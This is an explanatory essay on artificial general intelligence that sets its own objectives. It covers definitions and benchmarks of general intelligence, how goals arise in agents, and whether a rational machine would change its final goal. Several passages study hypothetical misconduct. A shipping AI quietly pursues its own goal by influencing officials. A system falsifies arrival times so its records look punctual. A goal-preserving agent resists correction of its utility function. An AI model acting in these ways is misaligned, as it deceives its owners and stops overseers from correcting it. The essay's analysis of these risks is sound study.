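# Artificial general intelligence that sets its own objectives: what it would be and how it could influence politics and economies

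## What such a system would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that would match or exceed people at most or all cognitive tasks. Several companies say they aim to build it, though researchers disagree about what would count as AGI. In one much-discussed version, the system would also improve its own capabilities and set its own objectives.

Suppose a shipping company hands its planning to such a machine. Within a year the system has mastered freight pricing, contract law and the customs rules of forty countries. It has also rewritten much of its own software, and each version plans better than the last. Then its goal changes from making a profit for the company to, say, assembling the most complete record possible of the Earth's weather. Very little would look different at first. The ships would still sail, because freight pays for sensors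 and computers. But the price of electricity, the membership of the port authority and the legislature's view of automated companies would all affect the weather record, and the system would have the money and expertise to influence them.

The same outward events could have other causes. The system might lobby the port authority because the company's owners told it to, in which case the owners hold the power. Or nobody might have planned the events, if thousands of firms hand their purchasing, hiring and dealings with officials to ordinary AI systems, one contract at a time, until people make few of the decisions that matter. In public debate, people often confuse these two cases with an AI pursuing goals it set itself, but the three would need different evidence and different remedies.

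The idea predates the technology. Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added the idea of self-improvement, describing a machine that designs better machines and so sets off an "intelligence explosion". In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

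### Agents, goals and utility

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A thermostat, one of the simplest agents, reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off. A goal, or objective, is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about. For a commuter, that might be being at her desk by nine. An agent can have a goal in this sense without feeling or wanting anything, so we can apply the definition to machines without first settling whether they have minds.

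An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. If someone takes evening shifts to pay for a piano, earning money is an instrumental goal. If she wants the piano only to play it, and plays for no further reason, playing is her final goal. If she lost interest in playing, she would no longer have this reason to work the shifts. In the shipping example, the weather record is the final goal, while freight income and friendly officials are instrumental ones. Agents often revise their instrumental goals as circumstances change. Whether a machine could revise its final goal, and why it would, is much more contentious.

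A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome to rank them by how well they serve an agent's goal. A tenant uses a crude utility function when they score flats by adding points for light and quiet and subtracting points for rent and distance, then take the flat with the highest total. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard theory is that, for each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the action with the largest sum.

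### Three properties that can come apart

The scenario combines generality, self-improvement and the ability to choose goals, but a machine can have one of these without the others, and a very capable machine can have none of them.

| System | Works across many fields | Improves itself | Chooses its own final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program such as IBM's Deep Blue | No | No | No |
| A general chatbot | Yes | No | No |
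| A program that tunes its own code to raise a fixed score | No | Yes | No |

A chatbot can discuss tax law and sonnets in one conversation without its program changing. The self-tuning program may get better every hour at a task such as compressing video, but its objective remains the one its programmers chose. None of the three has what the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls full autonomy, the capacity to decide one's own final goal. Products sold as "autonomous" generally have the weaker directed autonomy, which is the capacity to choose means without supervision in service of a goal that someone else gave. The shipping system had directed autonomy for as long as it worked for the company's profit.

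### Definitions of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007) give the most abstract definition in *Universal Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They derived it from the common features of definitions of human intelligence they had collected.

They then turned the sentence into mathematics. In their framework, an environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well things are going. In one of their examples, a betting game, someone tosses two coins, the player guesses how many heads will come up, and a right guess wins the coins. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an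 intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

The measure itself, written Υ (upsilon), is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect to collect in environment μ, where the total reward in any environment is capped at 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes ten bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes eleven bits has a weight of 1/2,048. The sum covers every environment that meets the reward cap and whose probabilities a computer could in principle calculate. To score highly, an agent must do well in most simple environments and tolerably in many complicated ones.

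Deep Blue does badly by this standard. It would get a lot of reward at chess, but chess is one of infinitely many environments and has a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. They do not know how a human would rank, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

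The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Legg and Hutter point out that ordinary intelligence tests already reward its use: after 2, 4, 6, 8 the "correct" answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. The choice of weights matters because different weights could rank the same agents differently. No computer can calculate K exactly, so Υ defines intelligence but does not provide a test for it.

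The source of the reward is the part of this definition most relevant to machines with their own goals. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent, but this would limit each agent to one goal. They also considered telling the agent its goal in words, but this would assume that it understands language. They chose to have the reward come from the environment, much as a trainer guides a dog with treats. The agent always tries to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI would get the highest possible intelligence score by always picking the action expected to bring the most future reward, but it would not have chosen what counts as success.

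Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more practical scheme in 2023, which grades systems by how well they perform and how widely. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists its thresholds for general systems: a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The Go-playing program AlphaGo counts as a narrow Virtuoso. Morris and colleagues place the systems of around 2024 at only the lowest general grade, "Emerging". The scheme is based on results, not the processes that produce them, and it rates autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to a fully autonomous agent.

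The DeepMind levels, proposed by Morris and colleagues, are weak in how they treat breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the levels allowing only two values for breadth, "narrow" and "general", and proposed five degrees based on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, finds that existing benchmarks still do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

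*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to define that breadth using psychology. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results. They are grouped into ten domains worth ten points each, and a score of 100 means AGI.

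| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, which means neither could learn something new and retain it for weeks. Users get round this by feeding a model very long documents or past conversations each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. The total score can also mislead because, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, it is an arithmetic mean, so a complete failure in one domain lowers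 it by only ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia that severely limits what it can do, and they advise evaluators to publish the full profile of domain scores.

This definition excludes independent action, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out in its assessment of rival definitions of AGI. The paper credits the definition with fixing its ten domains in advance, so that nobody can declare success on a favourable few, but finds that it does not state whether performance on request is enough. A system that did everything well when asked, but nothing otherwise, might pass. Hendrycks and colleagues use separate terms for the other abilities in the shipping scenario. "Recursive AI" could carry out all of AI research and produce markedly better systems without human input. "Self-Sustaining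 AI" could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. They write that either could arrive before or after AGI.

Other definitions of AGI include autonomy. Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre treats AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system can meet these definitions without choosing its own final goals. For example, an obedient system could run a company unsupervised for years. Aguirre allows that an AGI might conceivably be completely obedient, though he thinks nobody knows how to make one so, and he contrasts it with a "more sovereign" kind that acts for its own reasons.

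### General capability in late 2026

The GPT-5 scores are from a 2025 model, and newer systems have since become much better at handling unfamiliar situations, which was supposed to be hard for them. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games. An AI agent must explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan effective actions, all without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

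In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The set-ups differ in their harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward the notes that the model selects. The other harness preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

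Press reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the site had made this comparison too, and corrects it to 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large increase. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, and often worked by turning an unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules.

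It had become clear in July how much the harness affects scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the more flattering set-up, but the finding fits the diagnosis by Hendrycks and colleagues that memory was the main bottleneck. Retaining reasoning during a game is still far from learning something and using it a month later, which the ARC-AGI-3 scores don't measure.

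The Next Web reports that ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI", and that its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The definitions support his view. Beating the median player at unfamiliar games resembles the "Competent" threshold of Morris and colleagues, but only for one kind of task, and the threshold requires that level of performance on most tasks. The games also don't test hearing, general knowledge or half the other domains on the psychologists' list.

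### Whether "general" means anything

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that better measurement would not help. His *Journal of Cyber Policy* article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), whose subtitle calls AGI an illusion, argues that nobody can define the point at which a machine that does many things becomes generally intelligent. It adds that machines can teach themselves only where they have a clear criterion of success. The Internet Governance Project's (2024) summary of an earlier paper of his lists three connected fallacies: general intelligence, the attribution of human-like motives to machines, and an exaggerated idea of the power that superior calculation brings.

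He is largely right about the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues set a definite line at 100%, but the score depends on ten equal weights, which they describe as one possible configuration among many. In the scheme of Morris and colleagues, what counts as "most tasks" depends on who draws up the list of tasks. Legg and Hutter's measure has no threshold. The question of whether a particular model "is" AGI may therefore have no correct answer, and announcements that AGI has arrived deserve suspicion.

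Generality can be real without having a sharp boundary. "Wealthy" has no sharp boundary either, yet people compare incomes without difficulty. On Legg and Hutter's scale, one agent can be more general than another without either being simply "general", and a program that learns dozens of unfamiliar games is more general than Deep Blue on any reasonable reading of the word. The shipping scenario doesn't need a threshold, only a system skilled enough to trade, draft contracts, persuade officials and plan over years, and researchers can test each of those skills separately.

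The point about criteria of success is the stronger of the two. A chess program can improve by playing against itself because the rules determine who has won each game, and it can play thousands of games an hour. A foreign policy has no such clear result, and historians may still be arguing about it fifty years later. ARC-AGI-3 weakens this objection somewhat, since nobody told Astra the goal of each game and it had to find out by acting. But the designers had given every game a goal, and the software could detect when the model reached it. The result is evidence that a machine can discover an existing criterion of success. How well it would learn where none exists is a separate question, and the answer probably varies from one part of society to another. A trading firm sees its profit daily, a party sees its vote every few years, and a government may never learn whether a reform worked.

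A machine that chose its own final goal would also have to supply the criterion itself. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark does not test whether a machine can do this, because it only measures progress towards goals that people wrote.

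## When an objective is a machine's own

The phrase "its own goals" covers several situations, which differ in who or what set the goal. Five of them can be put in a rough order, and the shipping system can illustrate each.

1. Carrying out a given goal. Someone specifies a state of affairs and the machine acts to bring it about. The company tells the system to get 200 containers to Santos by 1 June, on ships the company has already picked.
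2. Choosing sub-goals. Someone specifies the final goal, and the machine works out which instrumental goals will serve it. The company asks only for a profit, and the system decides to secure a berth at a cheaper port.
3. Generating goals from fixed motivations. Designers build in lasting preferences, and the machine produces new goals from them as circumstances change. Because it has a built-in preference for full holds, the system starts looking for cargo on a route nobody had mentioned.
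4. Acquiring an unintended goal in training. The machine comes out of training with a goal that differs from the one its developers meant to give it. They rewarded punctual deliveries, but the system now aims at records that look punctual, which it can also get by falsifying arrival times.
5. Revising a final goal on reflection. The machine examines its final goal, finds reasons to reject it and adopts another. The system gives up profit for the weather record.

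People decide less of the goal at each step of the ladder. The ladder is rough because ability doesn't rise steadily with each step. For example, a crude program can come out of training with an unintended goal even though it could never invent a task or question its purpose.

### Given goals and chosen sub-goals

Most work on AI agents assumes a given goal. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes the standard setup for agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Someone writes a goal in ordinary language. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and chooses its next action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. At the end, a reward function returns 1 if the agent achieved the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent may act inventively, but the goal is one of its inputs.

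An agent that can plan will also choose sub-goals. Yamada (2025) calls this weak autonomy in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*. It amounts to directed autonomy, and most of today's AI agents have no more than that. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) find that even agents that plan and use tools depend on outside instructions.

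Sub-goals can still surprise the person who gave the order. If a company tells a system to make a profit, the system might try to bankrupt a rival. But it would have no reason to continue once this stopped helping it make a profit, which is the objective the company chose.

### Goals from fixed motivations

In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, the computer scientists Luck and d'Inverno (1995) tried to define exactly when a machine counts as autonomous. They start with objects, which are things with features and possible actions. An object becomes an agent when it serves a goal, whoever's goal that is, so even a coffee cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which they define as desires or preferences that can prompt an agent to form and adopt goals.

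Luck and d'Inverno use motivations to explain where goals originate. The cup gets its goal from the coffee drinker, but if every agent took its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. Some agents must therefore generate their own goals, and they do so from their motivations. A goal describes a state of affairs. A motivation such as greed does not, but it can give rise to a goal, such as robbing a bank.

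Their main example is a robot that fits tyres on a car production line. Its three motivations are achievement, which they define as fixing tyres onto cars; hunger, or keeping up its power level; and self-preservation, or avoiding breakdowns. Normally the robot generates goals of attaching tyres. Without being ordered to, it replaces the current goal with recharging when its battery runs low, and generates the goal of pausing for a while if it is about to overheat.

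Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, call an agent's ability to generate its own goals the strong view of autonomy. The weak view, which is the more common use of the word, treats autonomy as independence and measures it in degrees. An agent can generate its own goals even if it needs help with every task.

The regress does not really end with the robot, because its motivations came from engineers who wanted tyres on cars. Luck and colleagues treat motivations as innate and suggest thinking of an agent as having a fixed range of them, which vary only in strength. The robot can therefore decide when to recharge, but it can't drop its motivation to fit tyres. It would fall short of what Yamada calls strong autonomy, which requires a system to set its own values as well as its goals, and to revise them when necessary. The word "strong" can mean different things in this literature, and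 a machine can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

### How an autotelic agent works

Researchers have built many systems that generate goals from fixed motivations. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call them autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". Their work builds on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Engineers usually choose the tasks and rewards in advance. Children, by contrast, constantly invent their own problems and learn from solving them, and autotelic agents are meant to do the same.

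In their framework, a goal consists of an embedding, which is a compact code that identifies the goal, and a goal-achievement function, which measures the agent's progress towards it. For a robot arm, the code might be the coordinates of a point in space, and the function might return success whenever the gripper comes within a centimetre of that point. The goal can also be a sentence such as "grow any blue object", and the function then has to check whether the sentence has come true.

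The agent then repeats a loop:

1. It observes the situation.
2. It samples a goal from those available.
3. It acts, using a policy, which is a rule that turns the situation and the current goal into an action.
4. It stores what happened and calculates its own reward with the goal-achievement function.
5. It updates the policy and, in more advanced versions, its goal codes, its goal-achievement function and the way it samples goals.

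The agent can learn even from a failed attempt. If the arm aimed at one point and reached another, the program can relabel the attempt as if the second point had been the goal, and the agent learns how to get there.

Sampling goals at random would waste time on tasks that are too easy or impossible. Many designers therefore use learning progress, the change in the agent's success rate on a task. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, tried this on a simulated robot arm with two cubes in front of it. The arm could practise reaching, pushing, picking and placing, or stacking, and the researchers could add impossible tasks, such as pushing a cube that was out of reach. The agent spent about a tenth of its attempts testing itself. For each type of task it calculated its success rate over the latest batch of tests and subtracted the rate from the batch before, which gave its learning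 progress, LP. The basic rule for choosing what to practise is:

P(task i) = |LP of task i| ÷ sum of |LP| over all tasks

Suppose success on task A rises from 0.90 to 0.91, success on B rises from 0.30 to 0.50, and success on C does not change. The learning progress is 0.01 for A, 0.20 for B and 0 for C, which adds up to 0.21. The agent picks B with probability 0.20 ÷ 0.21, or about 95%. It picks A, which it has almost mastered, about 5% of the time, and never picks C, where it is making no progress.

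The full rule reserves a share of the choices, ε, for picking at random:

P(task i) = ε ÷ N + (1 − ε) × |LP of task i| ÷ sum of |LP|

Here N is the number of tasks. With ε at 0.2, the probabilities become about 83% for B, 10% for A and 7% for C, so the agent occasionally checks whether C has become learnable. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the change counts, not its direction. If success on A later fell from 0.91 to 0.61 while B improved by another 0.20, A would get 60% of the non-random choices, so the agent would go back to the skill it was losing.

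To an observer, this would look like an agent with interests. It drops a task it is good at, works hard at one it is bad at and returns to an old skill when its performance slips. In a sense the agent does pick task B, since no person told it to and its designers may not know which task it is practising. But the designers decided that learning progress would determine the choice, listed the types of task and wrote the tests for success. If they had used a rule that favoured novelty, the same arm would have seemed to have different interests.

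More recent systems apply the method to LLM agents. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trained one in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. The agent learned to predict its success on each goal instead of testing itself on every one, and practice on one goal also updated its predictions for goals with similar meanings. It mastered all the goals, while the comparison methods failed unless experts had grouped the goals beforehand. The equations also contain a higher objective, the best average success across all the goals, and the researchers treat each goal the agent selects as a means to that end. *HERAKLES* (2025) addresses another limit, that progress stalls when each new goal takes longer to master than the last. It has an LLM direct a lower-level policy that handles the details.

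Designers can let agents do more of the goal-setting. Colas and colleagues describe agents that learn their own functions for measuring whether they have achieved a goal, and one that invents new goals by recombining words from earlier ones. The agents in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) write entire tasks for themselves in ordinary language. But the paper acknowledges that an agent's implementation or instructions always constrain its goals, even when the instruction is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". *Is this machine playing?* (2026) likewise argues that, in the field generally, an engineered signal or generator still defines what counts as progress.

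The program Agent57 gives another reason to doubt that generating a goal is enough to make it one's own. At the start of each training episode, it selects how to balance external rewards against built-in ones. Its creators did not describe this as choosing a goal. Colas and colleagues observe that the program becomes autotelic, meaning that it generates its own goals, if we count the selecting mechanism as part of the agent. But counting it that way changes nothing in the code. If a given goal can become self-generated just because we redraw the agent's boundary, then where a goal arises can't determine whose it is.

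### Goals that nobody chose

Training can also give a machine a goal that neither its developers nor the machine chose. Developers train a system for a design objective, the thing they want it to do well, but the goal the system itself pursues may differ. Similarly, ants help run complex colonies because evolution gave them the right instincts, though presumably no ant has the colony's success in mind.

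Suppose developers train a delivery robot in simulated warehouses and reward it for reaching the loading dock, which always has a green door. Going to the dock and going to the green door earn the same reward in every trial, so the reward doesn't determine which goal the robot learns. In a real warehouse where the canteen has the green door, the robot might deliver parcels there instead.

The robot may not have a goal at all. Some utility function fits almost any behaviour, even a stone lying still, so finding one that fits the robot's behaviour is little evidence of a goal. Blocking the robot's path would be a better test. If it finds a detour or opens a gate to get to the green door, it is acting to bring about an outcome. If it keeps driving into the obstacle, it has probably only learned a sequence of movements.

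A goal like this is the machine's own in the sense that it explains the machine's behaviour and no person wants it, but the machine did not choose it. This is misalignment, a gap between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended. It matters for politics and economies because a system could work against its owners without full autonomy. The unintended goal could also be much broader than one about a green door. For example, an agent that earned rewards by gathering resources in a small simulated world might come to pursue resources in general.

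### Giving oneself the law

Philosophers usually set a higher standard for autonomy. In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig takes this standard from Immanuel Kant, who saw autonomy as the capacity to "give oneself the law", or decide one's own goal or principle of action. An agent that decided by itself to devote its efforts to knowledge or justice would meet the standard, but an agent with a predetermined goal that it can't change would not, however cleverly it pursued that goal. Totschnig claims only that such an autonomous AI is possible in principle. Many writers on AI deny even that, because they think a rational agent would never change its final goal.

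Yamada tries to identify what a machine would need to meet this standard. The first level of his design consists of perception, memory, the ability to describe a situation, and movement. At the second level, an evaluation function combines what the machine perceives and remembers to select an action. These two levels give weak autonomy. Strong autonomy needs a third level, a self-modification function that can rebuild the other two, including the standards the machine uses to evaluate its actions. Yamada argues that ordinary reinforcement learning lacks this because people normally define the reward function in advance.

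A machine's goal can change without the machine revising it on reflection. If a hardware fault replaced profit with the weather record, the shipping system would have a new final goal without having reconsidered anything. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, propose that autonomy means acting for reasons, which would exclude this case. On their account, an autonomous action can be explained both by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only the first kind of explanation. But when someone holds their breath to stop the hiccups, we can explain it both by what happens in their brain and by their belief that it might work. Their reasons don't have to be good, only coherent enough to explain what they did. The output of a neural network would be just a cause, so a machine would also have to produce reasons that explain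 its behaviour.

Hooker and Kim derive ethics from this requirement by arguing that anyone who treats a reason as justifying an action must accept that it justifies the same action for everyone in that position. Someone who lies whenever it is convenient would have to accept everyone doing the same, but then nobody would believe the lies. They conclude that the liar's reasons are incoherent, so the lie is not an autonomous action, and that truly autonomous machines would therefore be ethical. This gives less protection than it seems to, because a machine that deceived people for incoherent reasons would still deceive them, even if it didn't count as autonomous.

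Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, take an intermediate position. They start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should infer people's objectives but remain uncertain about them, so that they have an incentive to ask before acting. Such a machine would reason about ends, but its designers would still have chosen its final goal of serving human wishes. Wright and Sparks want machines to also assess which ends are good, since people sometimes want things that are not. They do not require autonomy in Kant's sense, which they think machines may never have.

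### Four hard cases

A bad result doesn't prove that a machine has a goal of its own. Suppose an owner sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, but its sensor reads three degrees too low, so it keeps the room at 23, which nobody wanted. The simpler description is that the thermostat still has the owner's goal and bad information, not that it has an unintended goal, so it still seems to belong at the bottom of the ladder. Correcting the reading would bring the room back to 20, whereas better information about the building would not stop a robot whose goal really was green doors.

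Totschnig uses the self-driving car as an example of autonomy in the weak engineering sense. The passenger gives the destination and the car chooses the route. If the car stops to recharge on the way to the airport, recharging is a sub-goal. But its makers could build in a lasting preference for a full battery. The car would then drive to a charger at night with no passenger and no trip planned, and would meet Luck and d'Inverno's definition of an autonomous agent. Few people would say the car had a purpose of its own, which suggests that the definition is too broad.

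Bostrom's paperclip-maximising machine is far more powerful than the car, but it may be no higher on the ladder. If its makers told it to produce as many paperclips as possible, it is pursuing their goal, and conquering the Earth is a sub-goal. If they only wanted a well-run factory and training led it to maximise paperclips instead, that goal is unintended. The two machines might behave identically, but preventing the first requires better instructions, while preventing the second requires better training. Neither is fully autonomous while its goal is fixed.

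Hooker and Kim would deny that either machine acts autonomously when it overrides people's plans. They argue that anyone who overrides other people's plans must accept that others could override theirs for the same reasons, which they consider a contradiction. But a paperclip maximiser might accept this consistently, because it would have a reason to let someone take it apart if that would produce more paperclips.

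The fourth case is a woman whose parents raised her to take over the family hotel. At thirty-five she thinks about what the work did to their health and decides to become a nurse. If she wanted to run the hotel for its own sake, she has revised a final goal on reflection. If she wanted to run it only to please her parents, she has dropped an instrumental goal, which agents do all the time. Even she might find it hard to tell which it was. She may also have judged the hotel by standards she learned from the same parents, such as the idea that people should look after each other. Nobody chooses goals without starting from some inherited values, so it would be unfair to require a machine to do so.

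### The objection from training

A sceptic could say that none of these distinctions matter, because training caused all of a trained system's goals. Its developers chose the data and the rewards and decided when to stop training. On this view, a machine's rejection of its final goal would be just another effect of its training.

The usual reply is that upbringing causes human goals too. Hooker and Kim quote a textbook by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who writes that our genes, upbringing and society have conditioned us to restrict our choices. They add that a brain scanner can detect changes a few seconds before someone decides to move a finger. Reasoning is a physical process like any other, and if a goal couldn't be one's own because it had a cause, people would not have goals of their own either. Hooker and Kim instead ask whether the agent's reasons also explain the behaviour.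 They concede that this test may not resolve the problem of free will and determinism, but it does distinguish holding one's breath from hiccuping, and it could in principle draw the same distinction for a machine.

The sceptic's better argument is that developers have more control over a model's goals than parents have over a child's. Parents have to compete with teachers, friends and books, and they can't repeat a childhood that turned out badly. Developers can discard a model, change the rewards and train another until they get the goal they want. They can often alter the finished system as well. If the woman's parents could have restored her enthusiasm for the hotel on the evening she resigned, we would hesitate to call her later goals her own.

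This argument is strongest against autotelic agents, whose designers wrote the rule that picks the goals and can rewrite it. It is weaker when training has produced an unintended goal, because the developers' control has already failed. But such a machine may be unable to examine its goal, in which case it would fail the test of acting for reasons it could assess. To own its goals as an adult does, a machine would need that ability, and its decisions would also have to stand when its developers disagreed with them. Developers who keep the power to correct a system's goals as a safeguard therefore withhold part of what would make those goals its own.

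## Whether a rational machine could change its final goal

Bostrom and the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro think a rational agent would never have a reason to replace its final goal, even if it could examine that goal. Totschnig, who disagrees, calls their reasoning the finality argument. If they are right, the shipping system could not have reasoned its way from profit to the weather record, and the change would have to be explained by a fault or tampering.

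### The finality argument

As Totschnig reconstructs it, the argument has four steps:

1. A rational agent has a well-defined final goal. Without one it would have no basis for choosing, so it would either do nothing or act arbitrarily.
2. The agent judges every action by how well it serves the final goal it has now.
3. Replacing that goal is also an action, and it makes the present goal less likely to come about, because the agent will stop working towards it.
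4. A rational agent therefore never replaces its final goal.

Suppose an agent values only paperclips. It expects to make 1,000 if it keeps this goal. If it switches its goal to making stamps, it expects 10 paperclips, which are already on the production line, and 5,000 stamps. It would value the stamps after the switch, but it has to decide beforehand, when it scores both futures by paperclips alone. It therefore keeps its goal, and would do so even if it expected five million stamps. It would switch only if it expected that to lead to more than 1,000 paperclips.

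Totschnig also gives a shorter version of the argument. An agent needs a higher goal to justify dropping a lower one. For example, someone saving for a piano might give up evening shifts for better-paid work. By definition, no goal ranks above a final goal, so an agent could not justify dropping it.

If the argument is right, a superintelligent machine with an absurd goal would pursue it until nothing else was left, however much it learned. It also follows that if a machine's makers successfully gave it the goal of serving humanity, it would do so permanently. This is why Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it is so important to get the first goal right.

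### A mathematical test

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. In their model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the utility function it will use from the next step on. The agent can keep its present function or swap it for any other. It adds up the utility it expects at each future step, and a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less:

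value = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Each u lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the highest possible value is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

Their example is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface, which has a bug that lets the agent replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens on the board. Suppose its play earns an average of 0.6 per step while it tries to win, and would earn 0.1 if it stopped trying. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

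| Type of agent | Scores the future by | Foresees that it would play worse | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function it will have then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present function | No | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present function | Yes | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent takes the perfect score. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options and might wreck its own goal by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that after any change a realistic agent makes to itself, its choices will be as good as before, judged by its original utility function. It might speed up its code, but it would not abandon its chess goal. They note that an earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), showed only that at least one of the best strategies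 involves no self-modification, while their result applies to every best strategy.

The finality argument therefore holds for one of the three designs. A defender could reply that the hedonistic agent's real final goal was always a high score and never changed. But its designers thought they had built a chess player. If the goal that lasts may not be the one they wrote down, the argument gives them much less assurance about what their machine will do.

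Realistic agents have a drawback too. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent would resist their attempts to correct it, because the correction would also score badly under its current function. And if they intended the function to improve as the agent learned what people value, the agent would have an incentive to stop learning.

### The blue wall

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges the argument on different grounds. Rationality requires an agent to take the means to its current goals, so once the agent abandons a goal, rationality no longer requires it to pursue that goal. On this view, an agent that drops a goal does not behave irrationally at any point, before or after.

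In an online debate about *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she no longer cares about the wall. The critic argued that she made her mistake on the first day, when she still wanted a blue wall and knowingly gave up the motivation she needed to finish it. A co-author of the paper answered that preserving a goal is usually useful, but that instrumental rationality does not require it. He added that he was not predicting that an AI would abandon its goals.

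They are talking about different kinds of goal. If Marian wants the wall to be blue whatever she later thinks of it, the critic is right, and she is in the position of the realistic chess player. But some goals matter to people only for as long as they have them. Someone who intends to finish a crossword tonight loses nothing if she stops caring about crosswords over dinner. A machine with goals of this second kind could drop them without making a mistake. The finality argument does not rule out such a machine, because it assumes that goals are of the first kind.

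### Objections from human behaviour

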